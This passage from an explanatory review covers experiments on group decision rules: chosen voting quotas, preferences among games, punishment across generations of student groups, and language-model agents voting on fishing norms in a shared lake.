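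Other ways of voting may work less well. Balmford and colleagues cite a study by Milinski and others (2016) in which electing representatives to decide for the group lowered overall cooperation. The results for the median vote may therefore not apply to a village that elects a headman.

### Choosing the quota

Groups can also choose their own decision rules. In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock argued that a rational person choosing a quota would weigh two drawbacks. A low quota makes the group more likely to adopt something the person dislikes, while a high quota makes agreement slow and difficult, especially since every member whose consent is essential can hold out for concessions. The best quota minimises the sum of the two drawbacks, so it could be one member, a majority, everyone or any number in between.

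In *An experimental investigation of the calculus of consent*, Hoffer and Niederjohn (2025) had 17 groups of five choose their own voting rules. In each of nine rounds, a group first chose how many yes votes a proposal would need, before members knew which outcomes they would prefer. The group then had to agree on a point on a grid, on which each member had a different favourite point. Members started each round with $30 and lost money for every unit of distance between their favourite point and the group's choice. One randomly selected member made the proposals and paid a fee from the group's money for each vote they asked to see.

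The table gives the average quota that members asked for.

| Loss per unit of distance | Each vote costs $0.50 | Each vote costs $1 | Each vote costs $2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | 2.8 | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| $0.25 | 3.1 | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| $0.50 | 3.7 | 2.7 | 2.3 |

As the theory predicts, members wanted lower quotas when votes cost more and mostly wanted higher ones when they had more to lose from a bad decision. But the size of the possible loss made a clear difference only when votes were cheap. When each vote cost $2, members wanted a quota of just over two votes however much they stood to lose. No group chose unanimity. In seven of the 153 rounds, a group failed to reach its own quota of three or four votes, and its members earned nothing.

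Hoffer and Niederjohn also conclude that lower quotas led to higher profits, but the evidence for this is weak. Two of the average group profits they list for a quota of one are $318 and $178.50, although five people with $30 each can't have more than $150 in total. Groups also chose their own quotas, so those that chose low ones may have differed from the others in ways that affected their earnings. And because every vote cost money, a low quota was bound to save money.

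Experimenters have to assign a quota to learn what effect it has. Hoffer and Niederjohn describe a 2014 experiment by Dougherty and colleagues on majority rule and unanimity. Groups under majority rule were quicker to reach an outcome that nobody could improve on without making somebody else worse off, and they were more likely to end with such an outcome. This may be because unanimity lets any member block an improvement.

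An earlier experiment by Walker and colleagues (2000) gives some support to unanimity. Some groups chose between majority rule and unanimity before voting on how to divide a resource, while the experimenters assigned a rule to the others. Groups that chose their own rule were more likely to pick the division with the highest total payoff. Among these groups, when members had symmetric preferences, those using unanimity came closer to that division than those using majority rule. Choosing the rule may have helped members understand the problem, or groups that understood it may have chosen unanimity.

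### What people look for in a rule

Whatever the procedure, a group can adopt a better rule only if enough members recognise it as better. In *Institutional Preferences in the Laboratory* (Zhong, Jacoby and colleagues, 2025), 301 people each played two simple two-player games, six times each, and then chose which one to keep playing. The experiment used eight games, which covered every combination of three features. Efficient games had all payoffs doubled, fair games had possible payoffs that added up to the same total for both players, and stable games had only one outcome from which neither player would gain by changing their choice alone.

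When the alternative was a game with none of the features, 86% of participants preferred the efficient game, 55% the fair one and 43% the stable one. Yet stability had by far the largest effect on cooperation, defined as any outcome that paid more than zero. Pairs cooperated 94% of the time in the stable game, 56% in the efficient one and 49% in the game with none of the features.

Players can see doubled payoffs by looking at the game, but they have to think about each other's choices, or gain enough experience, to notice that one game goes wrong less often. Overlooking this resembles the mistake of voters who notice a tax but underestimate how much it will change other people's behaviour. It could also stop a population from improving step by step, because only half of the participants wanted to add stability to a game that was already efficient. However, the estimates are rough, with a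 95% confidence interval of 22% to 65% for the 43% who preferred the stable game, and six rounds may be too few for people to learn what a game is like.

Each participant chose alone, so the experiment measures individual preferences before they are combined into a group decision. The response curve for majority rule implies that a random group of five such people would adopt the efficient game 98% of the time and the stable game 37% of the time. A majority vote would therefore strengthen the preference for visible gains and make groups even less likely than individuals to choose the stable game.

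### Punishment over generations

In an experiment much like the chains that Molho and colleagues proposed, Baum and Richerson studied punishment in successive groups of ten students. In each of ten rounds, members could put up to 50 cents into a common fund, which the experimenters doubled and divided equally. Members could also choose to punish, which imposed a 10-cent fine on everyone who had contributed less than a chosen amount. The fines added up, so someone punished by three members was fined 30 cents.

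A member who contributed nothing kept 50 cents but gave up a 10-cent share of the doubled money, so it took four punishers to cancel the 40-cent gain. Each member decided alone whether to punish, without a group vote, after the experimenter read aloud the members' anonymous messages. After the tenth round, members either left written advice for the next group or could return as experienced members of it. The experimenters varied the cost of punishing between chains of groups but kept it the same through almost all of each chain.

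| Cost of punishing | Average number of punishers in the last three generations |
|---|---|
| Free | 8.2 |
| 1 cent | 4.2 |
| 2 cents | 1.0 |
| 5 cents | 2.6 |

In all four chains with a 1-cent cost, punishment first became rare, then increased over the generations until about enough members punished to remove the gain from free-riding. When punishing cost 2 or 5 cents, it never became established. The formula comparing a supporter's expected gain from being pivotal with the cost of support may explain why. Suppose one member contributes nothing and each of the other nine punishes with a probability of 20%. The chance that a given punisher supplies the deciding fourth fine is then about 15%. If that fine leads the free-rider to contribute 50 cents in the next round, everyone gains 10 cents, so punishing is worth about 1.5 cents to the punisher, which covers a cost of 1 cent but not 2.

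Newcomers punished 14% of the time when one experienced member or none recommended it, and 38% of the time when two did. When punishing was free, so many members punished that the fines sometimes wiped out much of what the group had earned. A binding vote to fix the fine at 40 cents could have prevented excessive fines and spared members the uncertainty about whether enough others would punish. But the experiment included no such vote, so it can't show whether students would have adopted one. There were also only a few chains at each cost of punishing, and most groups contributed a lot even when they rarely punished.

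### Language models that vote on a norm

In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025) had groups of language-model agents fish in a shared lake for up to 50 rounds. The agents could see how well others were doing, punish each other, and propose and vote on a norm for the whole group. Groups that could neither vote nor learn from others' results lasted 16 rounds on average before the fish ran out or an agent starved. Groups that could only learn from others lasted 18, and groups that could only vote lasted 27. Groups that started with selfish instructions and could only vote lasted 38, which suggests that copying successful agents can do harm when those agents are overfishing. As in the median-vote games with people, a collective decision helped preserve a shared resource, but the resemblance is limited because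 these agents were free to ignore the norm. The researchers checked their design against findings about people by using simple programmed agents, not human participants. Results also varied a lot between models, all of which are now old. With voting alone, groups based on GPT-4o lasted 17 rounds, while groups based on the other models averaged 32.

### Which comparisons isolate the aggregation rule

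The recount by Balmford and colleagues is the purest comparison because it changes only how the decisions are counted, while the people, their information and their decisions stay the same. However, it leaves out how people respond to a procedure, which seems to be a large part of the effect. The comparisons between median votes and free choice include that response. The difference in their outcomes is due to the procedure, since the experimenters assigned people to procedures at random and kept the pool, the limit and the possible payments the same. The same is true of the vote that bound only three members, except that its more complicated instructions may also have affected the outcome. Experiments that assign majority rule or unanimity can isolate the effect of the quota.

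In the experiment by Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach, the two communities differ in their incentives and their members, and neither makes a collective decision. Hilbe and colleagues keep the authorities the same, but their movers and voters differ in how often they choose and whom they end up grouped with. Hoffer and Niederjohn vary the costs of deciding and observe which quota people want, not what effect a quota has. Baum and Richerson vary an incentive, the cost of punishing, under a single procedure. In the experiment with AI agents, removing the vote also removes an announcement that every agent reads, so announcing a norm without a vote might have helped just as much.

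None of these experiments assigns otherwise identical groups to decide by leader, majority vote or unanimity and then follows them over several generations. The models make their most specific predictions about this case. For example, they predict that a low quota speeds up the spread of a better rule while few people support it, and that a high quota protects the rule once most people do.
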